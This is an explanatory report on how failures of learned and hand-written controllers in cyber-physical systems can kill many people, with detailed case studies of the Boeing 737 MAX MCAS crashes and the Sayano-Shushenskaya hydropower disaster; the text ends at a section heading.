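# Machine-learned controllers in vehicles, infrastructure and industrial plants: how their failures could kill many people

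## How a controller can kill many people, and what changes when it is learned

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software reads sensors and moves physical parts. Airliners, cars, power stations, chemical plants and electricity grids all contain such systems. The controller is the part of the software that turns measurements into commands to valves, brakes, motors or control surfaces. Engineers traditionally wrote all its rules by hand. In 2012, neural networks (models with many adjustable numbers that a training program fits to examples) became much better at recognising objects in photographs. Since then, engineers have increasingly given parts of the controller's job to learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error.

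Hand-written control software has already contributed to accidents with more than a hundred deaths each. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people in total, after wrong sensor readings set off an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. A fault in a machine-learned component can kill many people through the same physical routes, but it differs in how it arises and in how hard it is to find before anyone gets hurt.

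### The control loop

Adaptive cruise control, a common feature of new cars, shows how the parts fit together. The driver sets a speed, and the car holds it until a slower vehicle appears ahead, then drops back to keep a gap. The sensor is a radar or camera. A stage called perception turns its echoes or pixels into a description of the surroundings, such as a vehicle 40 metres ahead that is getting closer by 3 metres every second. The controller compares this gap with the desired one and computes how hard to brake. The brakes are the actuator, and the moving car is the physical process. As the car slows, the gap changes, and a fraction of a second later the sensor measures it again and the loop repeats.

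Every action changes the next measurement, so an error in one part spreads to the others. If the perception system stops detecting the vehicle ahead, the controller receives a description of an empty road and accelerates, as its designers intended for an empty road.

A learned component can sit at several points in this loop. In cars it often handles perception. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes a typical self-driving car with eight separate vision components in its perception stage alone. A learned component can also control the machine directly, for example by turning speed and distance measurements into a brake command. Engineers often train such a controller by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which the training program tries to maximize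 a numerical reward. A learned component can also set targets for other controllers, such as the speed of every car on a motorway or the temperature that a hand-written controller maintains in a chemical plant. A bad target is hard to notice because the controllers below it still work normally and accurately steer the system towards a dangerous value.

### Four routes to many deaths

How many people die depends mostly on what the software moves and who is nearby. The same wrong distance reading that makes a warehouse cart break a shelf can kill everyone on board an airliner coming in to land.

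The most familiar way a controller can kill many people is by causing an accident in a vehicle carrying them. Aircraft, trains, ferries and buses can each carry dozens or hundreds of people under one set of controls, and in the air there may be only minutes to correct a mistake. The number on board roughly limits how many can die, apart from people on the ground.

Stored energy and toxic material have no such limit. By moving a valve, which takes little energy, a controller can release energy or poison that took months to accumulate in a reservoir, a reactor or a tank of chlorine. The death toll then depends on how much is released and how many people are within reach, many of whom may have nothing to do with the plant.

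The loss of a service can also kill people. When electricity, water treatment or an emergency telephone line fails, people can die far from the faulty machine and hours or days later, on home ventilators, in unheated flats or in hospitals whose generators have run out of fuel. Researchers often have to estimate the toll by comparing the number of deaths with the normal number. The National Academies mention this danger for power grids under machine-learned control, and include hospitals and communication networks among the services that an attack could disrupt.

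Finally, one fault can affect many machines at once. A single car can rarely kill ten people, but a manufacturer may install the same program in a million cars, and each copy makes the same mistake in the same circumstances. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised, contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of one fault in their decision-making. In Wuhan and San Francisco, robotaxis in the same fleet have since stopped together, a milder form of this failure.

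One of these routes can lead to another. For example, the loss of a service such as grid power can stop a chemical plant's cooling pumps and cause a toxic release.

From here on, a "mass-fatality accident" means one accident, or one fault acting in many places, that kills ten or more people. This threshold excludes nearly all ordinary car crashes and includes the loss of a small passenger plane, but five or twenty would be just as defensible. Whether to add up deaths from the same fault in different places matters more than the exact number, as the record of Tesla's cars will show.

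### How engineers keep such systems safe

Safety engineers start with hazard analysis. They list the ways a system could do harm, look for the causes of each, and estimate its risk, which combines how often the harm would happen and how severe it would be. If the risk exceeds what society tolerates for that use, the engineers change the design or add safeguards, then test whether each safeguard meets its specification. For a storage tank, the list would include overfilling, with causes such as a stuck valve, a level sensor that reads too low, or a controller that opens the inlet instead of closing it.

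Engineers usually guard against parts that wear out by installing duplicates. If two level sensors each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. But dirt in a shared pipe can block both sensors, or one technician can calibrate both wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and even a small share of such failures removes most of the benefit of the spare. Software is especially prone to them. Two computers that run the same neural network on the same image will make the same error, and two different networks may do so as well if their designers trained them on data with the same gap.

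Many machines have a safe state, a condition in which they can stay without causing harm. For example, a lathe can stop and a car can park. An airliner in flight has no safe state until it has landed, and a complete shutdown of a power grid is itself an accident. Even a car is not always safe once it has stopped. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in the United States involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The public cannot tell why the cars were stationary because Tesla redacted the reasons.

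An independent protection layer prevents an accident without relying on the controller it guards against. On the tank, it might be a float switch at 90 per cent, wired to its own shut-off valve. The switch must not take its reading from the controller's level sensor, or one bad sensor would make both fail. Engineers have built software versions for learned controllers, called safety filters, which check each command before it reaches the machine.

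With such measures engineers aim for very low failure rates. The National Academies describe a common scale of safety integrity levels, from 1, which might be enough for the traffic lights at a crossing, to 4, for the electronic flight controls of an aircraft. The strictest target is about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years, of continuous running. Nobody can demonstrate such a rate just by driving or flying and waiting for failures, so engineers argue for it from the design, the tests of each part and the independence of the safeguards. This method has worked very well in aviation. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, at which rate a person flying once a day could expect a fatal accident after about 25,000 years.

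### What learning changes

This method requires a written specification of what the software should do. For a learned component, as the National Academies point out, a set of training examples takes the place of that specification. Developers often use learning because they cannot write one. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, for example. But the training examples cannot cover every combination of inputs, so the training program determines how the component behaves on the rest.

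A small example shows what can go wrong. For years an operator has worked the inlet valve of a tank by hand. Let L be the level in the tank and u the opening of the valve, both in per cent. The operator always stopped filling at 80, so the records hold no level above that. An engineer now fits a formula to the records and obtains two candidates:

- Closing rule: u = max(0, 80 − L)
- Reopening rule: u = 80 − L + 3 max(0, L − 80)

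The expression max(0, x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. At every level up to 80, the last term of the reopening rule is zero, so both formulas reduce to 80 − L and match the records without error. At L = 95, the closing rule gives max(0, −15) = 0, which shuts the valve. The reopening rule gives −15 + 45 = 30, which opens the valve 30 per cent when the tank is nearly full.

Suppose a leak from another pipe lifts the level to 81 before someone stops the leak. Assume that nothing drains the tank and that each 10 per cent of valve opening raises the level by one point a minute. Under the closing rule, the level stays at 81. Under the reopening rule, the valve opens by twice the excess over 80, so the excess grows continuously at 20 per cent a minute and the tank is full in about 15 minutes. An overflow of water would do little harm, but an overflow of petrol can form a cloud that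 ignites.

Both formulas are realistic, because max(0, x) is a standard building block of neural networks and a very small network could represent either one. Engineers usually test a fitted formula against records they held back, but that would not help here because those records also stop at 80. The float switch at 90 per cent would help. A written requirement that the valve be shut above 80 would also help, and an engineer could check the formula against it in a minute.

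This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The National Academies distinguish its causes. The training data may miss part of the intended range of use, as with the tank, or with a sign reader trained on few stop signs in heavy weather. The data may come from a simulator that differs from reality, which is hard to avoid when the situations of interest are too dangerous to stage. The mix of cases may also change. Training tends to increase accuracy on common cases by allowing more errors on rare ones, so the error rate rises when rare cases become frequent, for instance when a veterans' hospital adopts a diagnostic model from a university clinic.

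Even a small shift can cause failure. The National Academies describe a race in which a drone with a controller trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily outflew the learned controller. In another case, developers found that a model for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. Such a model can score well as long as the bears in the test pictures also stand in snow.

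A machine that stopped or alerted an operator on unfamiliar input would be much less dangerous, but nothing distinguishes the 30 that the reopening rule produces from any other valve setting. Image classifiers have a similar defect. One trained on cars, bicycles and pedestrians will ordinarily divide its probabilities among those labels even when the camera is pointing at a horse-drawn cart, and it can give one of them a high probability. Engineers can calibrate the model so that labels given a 99 per cent probability are right 99 per cent of the time, but this may not hold for a different mix of cases from the one they checked. They can also add a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm on unfamiliar input, but it is usually learned as well. According to the National Academies, it can miss a new object because a network learns only features that helped with its training task,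 and the object may differ in some other respect. Designers cannot check before deployment whether the novelties they used for testing resemble those the system will encounter.

Lastly, nobody can review a learned controller's behaviour line by line. An engineer who reads the reopening rule will spot the offending term, but a large network has millions or billions of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Reading them will not reveal that a region of the input space is missing. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, could in principle replace reading. For control systems, the classic version proves that a system that starts inside a set of safe conditions never leaves it. *Science of Safe AI* describes vision systems and neural-network controllers as hard to fit into such proofs. This is partly because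 of their size and partly because many of the properties people care about, such as "there is a car in this image", have no mathematical definition.

Hand-written software can also contain cases that nobody considered, and one in the 737 MAX's software was fatal. But a reviewer who asks the right question about hand-written code can usually answer it by reading the code, while a reviewer of a large network has to test inputs one at a time.

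### The gap in accuracy

The National Academies committee compared machine learning with the standards of safety engineering. On ImageNet, a well-known test in which models label photographs, an error rate of 5 per cent is considered excellent, and the best models get below 3 per cent. Critical subsystems are supposed to fail at rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The National Academies call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes the committee's chair, George Pappas, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent, while safety engineers want 99.9999999 per cent.

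The two figures measure different things. One counts mistakes per photograph. The committee gives no unit for the other, which engineers normally state per hour of operation. A mistaken label also need not cause an accident, because a car's camera takes many pictures a second. If errors in successive pictures were independent, a model with a 5 per cent error rate would get ten in a row wrong only about once in ten trillion tries. In practice errors cluster, because a pedestrian in an unusual posture still looks unusual in the next picture, and these clustered errors are the ones that matter for safety. The raw comparison therefore exaggerates the gap, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how the errors cluster.

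The National Academies committee's stronger argument is that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers care about the worst case. If one picture in a thousand shows an overturned lorry, a model trained for average accuracy can miss every one and lose only a tenth of a percentage point. The committee proposes that designers divide the intended use into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and design systems to allow for perception errors. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and gather more images. Pappas calls for guardrails around every learned component in a safety-critical setting, which amounts to the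 independent protection layer of traditional safety engineering.

A learned system is not necessarily worse than what it replaces. The committee stresses that tolerable risk differs from one use to another. Society has never held human drivers to one failure in a billion hours, so a robotaxi might miss that target by a wide margin and still save lives. The crash record of Waymo, a robotaxi operator, is relevant evidence on this question. Existing safeguards for airliners and chlorine tanks already come close to the strict targets, so the same error rate would make them much less safe.

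### The record up to December 2026

A search of public sources up to 4 December 2026 found no single accident with ten or more deaths that anyone had traced to a learned component. This shallow search used two general queries and did not look separately at industrial plants, aviation, railways, medicine or the armed forces, so it could easily have missed a case that appears only in a specialist investigation. The Milwaukee Independent, a local news outlet, complains that there is no clear accounting of deaths related to artificial intelligence in the United States. Its examples include military drones, but weapons that kill as intended are a different subject from controllers that fail.

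Incident databases are a poor substitute for such a count. The AI Incident Database lists the first 737 MAX crash, which killed 189 people, as incident 3, under the title *Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)*. A classification note in the entry says it is unclear whether the system used machine learning. MCAS did not use it; Boeing's engineers wrote the function by hand. The AI Incident Database describes its initial collection of more than 1,000 reports as "intentionally broad", which suits its purpose of helping developers avoid repeated mistakes, but filtering it for large death tolls would give a false impression of what learned software has done.

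The closest thing to a mass-fatality accident is a series of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 reported crashes and set 489 aside, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 13 of these frontal crashes killed a total of 14 people. Investigators could determine for 109 of the frontal crashes how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more.

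Fourteen deaths from one fault in many places would pass the threshold of ten, but it is unclear whether the fault lay in a learned component. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of the investigation, identifies the defect as a mismatch between weak measures to keep drivers attentive and a system that would operate in a wide range of conditions. The defect applied to about 2.03 million cars, which Tesla recalled in December 2023. The frontal crashes also point to perception or planning, because NHTSA describes a typical severe case as one in which the driver was not paying attention and the situation exceeded what Autopilot could detect or respond to. Cars of this class commonly use machine learning for such tasks. But NHTSA did not separate learned from hand-written parts, and it did not attribute any of the 14 deaths to an error of a trained model. Strictly,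 the case therefore does not count as a mass-fatality accident traced to a learned component, though a more detailed investigation could have changed that.

Other tallies are higher but establish less. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths* (2023) covers the years up to June 2023. Tesla Deaths' *Digital record of Tesla crashes resulting in death*, a site that collects reports of fatal crashes, listed 65 Autopilot deaths by November 2025, whether or not the Tesla or its driver was at fault. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) later reported more cases from federal filings; FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance product. A newer NHTSA investigation, described in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, looks more directly at perception by examining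 how the cameras cope with glare and dust. It followed nine crashes, in which one person died. An investigator would have to show that all these deaths share a fault before counting them as one accident, and redactions in the federal records make that hard for anyone outside Tesla and the regulator.

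## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hand-written control function that trusted one sensor

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, contained no machine learning. Boeing's engineers specified when it should act and how far, and programmers turned those rules into ordinary code. On both flights that crashed, the code ran as specified, but the specification was faulty.

### What MCAS did

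The 737 MAX updates a 1960s airliner with larger, more efficient engines. To fit them under the low wing, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose pointed steeply up into the oncoming air, the engine housings produced extra lift ahead of the wing, so pilots needed less pull on the control column to raise the nose further. Certification rules require the pull to keep increasing as the aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift. Boeing added MCAS to restore the heavier feel.

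The key measurement for MCAS was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A small vane on each side of the 737 MAX's nose turns with the airflow, and a sensor measures how far it has turned. Both flight control computers contained MCAS, but only one was in charge on each flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. The left computer was in charge for the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated between flights.

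MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps (panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) were fully retracted, and the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which can pivot as a whole through about 17 degrees. This movement is called trim, and the cockpit scale shows it in degrees, with zero at the extreme nose-down end. Pulling the column moves only the elevators, smaller panels at the back of the stabiliser, and a badly placed stabiliser can overpower them.

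Pilots could stop and reverse MCAS with thumb switches on the control wheel, but using the switches also reset it. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again. Boeing assumed that pilots would return the aircraft to neutral trim each time. It had limited how far each activation could move the stabiliser but not the number of activations, so the movement could build up if pilots reversed only part of it. If each activation moved the stabiliser 2 degrees and the pilot reversed only 0.5 degrees, three rounds would leave it 4.5 degrees out of place.

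An older safeguard would have interrupted this cycle. On the 737, pulling the column back normally stops the stabiliser motor from pushing the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active. The remaining safeguard was a pair of switches on the centre console that cut all power to the motor.

### Lion Air 610

In late October 2018, the captain's speed and altitude displays failed on several flights of a two-month-old Lion Air 737 MAX. The left angle-of-attack sensor had an intermittent break in its wiring. The aircraft's electronics detected the invalid signal and replaced the affected numbers with warning flags. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor with a used one from another aircraft.

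The replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had miscalibrated it while refurbishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Because its wiring was intact, the sensor passed the electronics' check for faulty circuits despite the wrong angle, which made it more dangerous than the one it replaced.

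A test after installation should have caught the error. The engineer lacked the recommended test equipment, so he used an approved alternative: holding the vane in three positions and checking the value at each. He did not record the values. He later gave investigators photographs as evidence of the work, but one showed a time before the part arrived and others showed a different aircraft.

That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta. The left control column shook for the whole flight, warning of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew eventually used the console switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, then continued to Jakarta and landed. They reported a warning light and speed and altitude readings that disagreed, but did not mention the shaking column or their use of the switches. Technicians in Jakarta flushed air-pressure lines, cleaned a connector and released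 the aircraft for flight.

Another message might have directed them to the sensor. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angles differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. By mistake, the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator. About a fifth of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

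Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta at about 06:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The left control column began to shake as the nose wheel left the runway, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Two minutes later the flaps were fully retracted, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for about 10 seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and applied nose-up trim 11 seconds after the movement began. MCAS could not act with the flaps extended, but neither pilot had any way of knowing this.

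About three minutes later the crew retracted the flaps again, without any recorded discussion. Over the next five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times. The captain countered every push and kept the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him over a minute to find, and answering frequent instructions from air traffic control. Neither pilot identified the moving stabiliser as the problem.

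At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The trim stood at 5.4 when MCAS next acted.

| MCAS starts | Nose-down movement (seconds) | First officer's nose-up trim (seconds) | Trim reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 06:31:15 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 06:31:27 | 8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 06:31:43 | 4 | 2 | 0.3, before his last correction |

The first officer reversed only part of each MCAS movement, so the rest accumulated. He was pulling the column with 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms) of force while the aircraft descended at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The flight recorder stopped at 06:31:54, as MCAS was acting again.

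### Ethiopian Airlines 302

In November 2018, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, warned airlines that a false angle reading could be followed by repeated nose-down movement. They told pilots to treat this as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and to cut power to the stabiliser motor with the console switches. A separate message from Boeing described MCAS by name.

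Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Seconds after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading went wrong and the left control column began to shake. After the crew retracted the flaps and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down. The first officer recognised the emergency and called for the stabiliser trim cutout, and the pilots moved the switches.

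This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser well out of place, and the same switches had disabled the pilots' own electric trim. They tried to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the engines were still near take-off power, and at the resulting speed the force of the air on the tail was too great for them to move it. The captain then turned the electric trim back on, apparently to use his thumb switches, and this also reactivated MCAS. It acted again within seconds, and the aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

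This crew knew about MCAS but still crashed, because the correct response worked only if the pilots also controlled their speed and removed most of the nose-down trim before cutting power to the trim motor.

### Why Boeing judged one sensor enough

Aircraft designers classify each possible failure by its worst plausible effect. A "major" failure reduces safety margins and adds to the crew's workload, and may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure can destroy the aircraft, so it may occur no more than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which allowed the system to rely on a single sensor.

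Boeing relied on pilots to counter an unwanted nose-down movement, and federal guidance allowed it to assume that they would respond within about four seconds. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) includes an internal Boeing record of a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. The captain of Lion Air 610, who had no warning, took 11 seconds to apply nose-up trim after the first movement.

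Boeing's simulator tests for the classification also presented the stabiliser movement on its own. In reality, a false angle reading set off the column shaker and corrupted the speed and altitude displays before MCAS acted. In *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, asked the FAA to ensure that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly consider every alert the pilots might face at that moment. It made the same recommendation for all other US-certified transport aircraft.

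By a rough calculation, Boeing needed crews to fail no more than once in 10,000 false readings to meet the catastrophic target, assuming that a false reading occurs once in 100,000 hours and always triggers MCAS. Crews failed on two of the three flights described here. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, and two of them involved the same faulty sensor, but this record would be extremely unlikely if the true failure rate were one in 10,000.

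MCAS also became more powerful during development. The first version acted only in fast, tight turns, when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the air pushes less hard on the tail and the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, about four times the original. It also dropped the load requirement, so MCAS relied on the angle-of-attack sensor alone to detect a dangerous attitude.

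Regulators did not have a clear view of these changes. The FAA asked an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification. Reuters quotes the panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". The panel also concluded that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). According to AINonline (2019), the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in oversight to assess Boeing's work properly. The panel found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification work for the FAA.

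Pilots knew even less about MCAS, because neither the flight manual nor the training for the new model covered it. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to leave it out of the manual, on the grounds that pilots would rarely if ever encounter it and that the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure covered a failure. Boeing's safety case therefore relied on pilots to correct any failure of a function that Boeing had chosen not to tell them about.

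### Design, maintenance and crew

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, the assumptions about pilots, the missing alert, the miscalibrated sensor, the unproven installation test, incomplete maintenance reports and the crew's handling of the emergency. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. The FAA withdrew Xtra Aerospace's repair certificate. Xtra settled with the agency but told Malaysiakini that it disagreed with the findings.

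The US House committee put nearly all the blame on Boeing and the FAA. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee also cited production pressures. The inquiry was political, and the majority party's staff wrote the report, but its main technical points agree with those of the regulators' panel.

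Ethiopia's investigators went further, giving the probable cause as "Repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Flightradar24 noted that the US and French investigators both published separate comments, which is unusual.

The American objections concerned factors other than MCAS's role in the crash. In its first comments, NTSB (2022) said that the Ethiopian investigators had not adequately addressed human factors and had linked to an outdated version of its views instead of appending the latest one. The following month, NTSB (2023) agreed with the investigators about MCAS's role but disputed why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical defects dating from the aircraft's manufacture, which they believed had disabled the sensor's heater.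 The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the vane. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all operators four months earlier.

John Lauber, a former NTSB member, made a broader complaint in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. He argued that the Ethiopian investigators missed lessons about why the crew did not take effective action because they concentrated on Boeing. He has a point, since the next crew in a similar emergency will also need to manage its speed. The NTSB, a US agency, also has an interest in emphasizing the crew's role, because that shifts some of the blame away from an American manufacturer and regulator.

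The two crashes involved different airlines, and the sensors failed for different reasons. One crew knew nothing of MCAS, while the other had guidance and used the right switches. Both aircraft had the same MCAS design. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the first crash, but it would not have stopped a bird from damaging a sensor. Better flying might have prevented either crash. Only a change to the design would have removed the danger regardless of what damaged the sensor or who was flying.

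### The repair, and what would carry over

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. MCAS activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. Boeing also activated the missing alert and rewrote the manual, and the FAA required simulator training.

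Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right, so the new software disables MCAS when they disagree. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without it. The comparison would have prevented both crashes. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor at one point indicated 18 degrees and the right one minus 3.

Suppose instead that Boeing had trained a neural network to do the job of MCAS, using records of normal flights and the readings from both vanes. The two readings would agree in nearly all those records, so a rule that used only the left reading would fit the data as well as one that used the average or the lower value. With the Lion Air readings, the three rules would use 18, 7.5 and minus 3 degrees respectively, and only some would push the nose down. As with the water tank in the previous section, the records would not determine which rule the training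 program found. Engineers could add simulated sensor failures to the data, but only failures they had thought of.

A hand-written check that compares sensor readings before they reach the network would avoid this problem, and it would work as well as it does for MCAS. It would not catch a wrong command that the network gave in response to correct readings. It would also be hard to apply to cameras, because two images can differ even when both cameras are working properly, and the same glare can spoil both.

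The rule of one activation per event is harder to apply to a learned controller. MCAS activates when the angle of attack crosses a threshold, so programmers can count its activations. A network that issues a slightly different command many times a second may have no separate activations to count, so engineers would have to limit the total movement over a period instead. Limiting each movement separately would not be enough. On Lion Air 610, no single activation moved the stabiliser more than 2.5 degrees, but it still ended almost at its stop.

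Limited authority is the safeguard that carries over best to machine-learned controllers, because a cap on the command works however the software computed it. But it suits functions that assist a pilot better than those that do the whole job. MCAS needs only enough authority to change the feel of the column. A car's emergency braking needs the full force of the brakes, so a cap low enough to make false braking harmless would also make the system useless in a real emergency.

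Telling pilots about the system would help less if it were a large neural network. A manual can explain in a paragraph when MCAS acts and how to stop it. A manual for such a network could describe its purpose, limits and test results, but not the exact conditions under which it would act. The crew would be even less likely to recognise a false activation, so relying on them to correct one within seconds would be more dangerous.

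The largest difference is in the repair. Investigators of the 737 MAX could identify the rule that restarted MCAS after five seconds and the reliance on a single sensor, and programmers could rewrite both. With a neural network, engineers would first have to reproduce the failure by feeding the network the inputs from the accident. The Lion Air recorder held 1,790 kinds of measurement, including both angle-of-attack readings. That would be enough for a network that took the same inputs as MCAS, but one that used cameras would need the original images. The engineers would then vary the inputs to find the range that caused the failure, collect or simulate examples from that range, and retrain the network.

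Retraining adjusts many of a network's parameters at once, so it can change the network's commands in situations unrelated to the accident. The engineers would have to repeat all the earlier tests. Later work on collision avoidance showed that formal verification could replace some of that testing for some small networks. Regulators are still working out what evidence to accept for learned aviation software. Formal verification would have had a limited effect on MCAS itself, because the original code would have passed. Its specification called for the function to act again.

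## The Sayano-Shushenskaya power station: automatic load control that ignored a turbine's limits

On 17 August 2009, one of the ten turbines at Sayano-Shushenskaya, a hydroelectric station on the Yenisei river in Siberia, burst out of its mounting while software was adjusting the station's output to suit the grid. The flood that followed killed 75 people. Like MCAS, the software was conventional and hand-written, and its rules took account of the grid's needs but not the condition of the turbines. Accounts of the disaster describe no false measurement like the one that made MCAS push the nose down.

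### How automatic generation control works

All the generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the supply, which is 50 hertz in Russia. They slow down when customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, and speed up when customers draw less. If the frequency is off by about half a hertz, breakers start to disconnect parts of the grid, according to Don Erpenbeck, a specialist in large turbines, in a lecture included in Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022). These disconnections can spread and cause a blackout.

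Automatic generation control prevents this by raising and lowering the output of selected power stations. A program at a dispatch centre measures the frequency error and sends each station a new target for its total output. At the station, a group controller divides that total among the turbines. Each turbine's governor then opens or closes the wicket gates, a ring of pivoting vanes that regulate the flow of water.

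The Siberian grid was hard to balance because four aluminium smelters, whose demand can change abruptly, made up 70 per cent of the load in its eastern part. Frank Hamill, a hydropower engineer at the construction company Bechtel, described this background in a 2010 Water Power Magazine article. From 2002, the owners of the Siberian stations replaced manual load control with group controllers to keep the frequency steadier. The controller at Sayano-Shushenskaya could change a turbine's output by 30 megawatts (MW) a second. It formally entered service on 21 July 2009, less than four weeks before the accident, according to *Reflections on Russian Accident on August 17th 2009* (Kolesnikov, 2009), a summary of the official report for insurance engineers.

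### The rough range

The station used Francis turbines, in which water flows inwards through the wicket gates, turns a bladed wheel called the runner, and leaves downwards through an outlet called the draft tube. Near full power, the water leaves the runner with little spin. At partial power it is still spinning, and a rope-shaped vortex can form in the draft tube and whirl around the tube's centre. This causes pressure pulses that shake the whole machine at most a few times a second. Erpenbeck compares the shaking to an earthquake and says operators try to cross this power range quickly and rarely.

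Engineers had measured the ranges in full-scale tests in the late 1980s, as Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev (2021), in *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant*, report. The limits depend on the head, the height difference that drives the water. On the day of the accident it was 212 metres, which gave these ranges for Unit 2:

| Output (MW) | Status |
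|---|---|
| 0–265 | Allowed, but inefficient |
| 265–570 | Not recommended |
| 570–640 | Recommended |
| Above 640 | Forbidden |

A controller could have taken these limits into account. If two turbines must supply 800 MW between them, an equal split puts both at 400 MW, in the middle of the rough range, but a split of 200 and 600 MW keeps both out of it. Six turbines shared the regulating work that morning. If all six had the same ranges as Unit 2, they could have supplied any total from 0 to 3,840 MW without any of them staying in the rough range. Turbines would still have had to cross that range when the total changed.

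Kolesnikov writes that the group controller's design did not account for the power limits or vibration of individual turbines and set no criteria for choosing which one should respond first. The turbine manufacturer had not approved the algorithm.

### The night of 16–17 August

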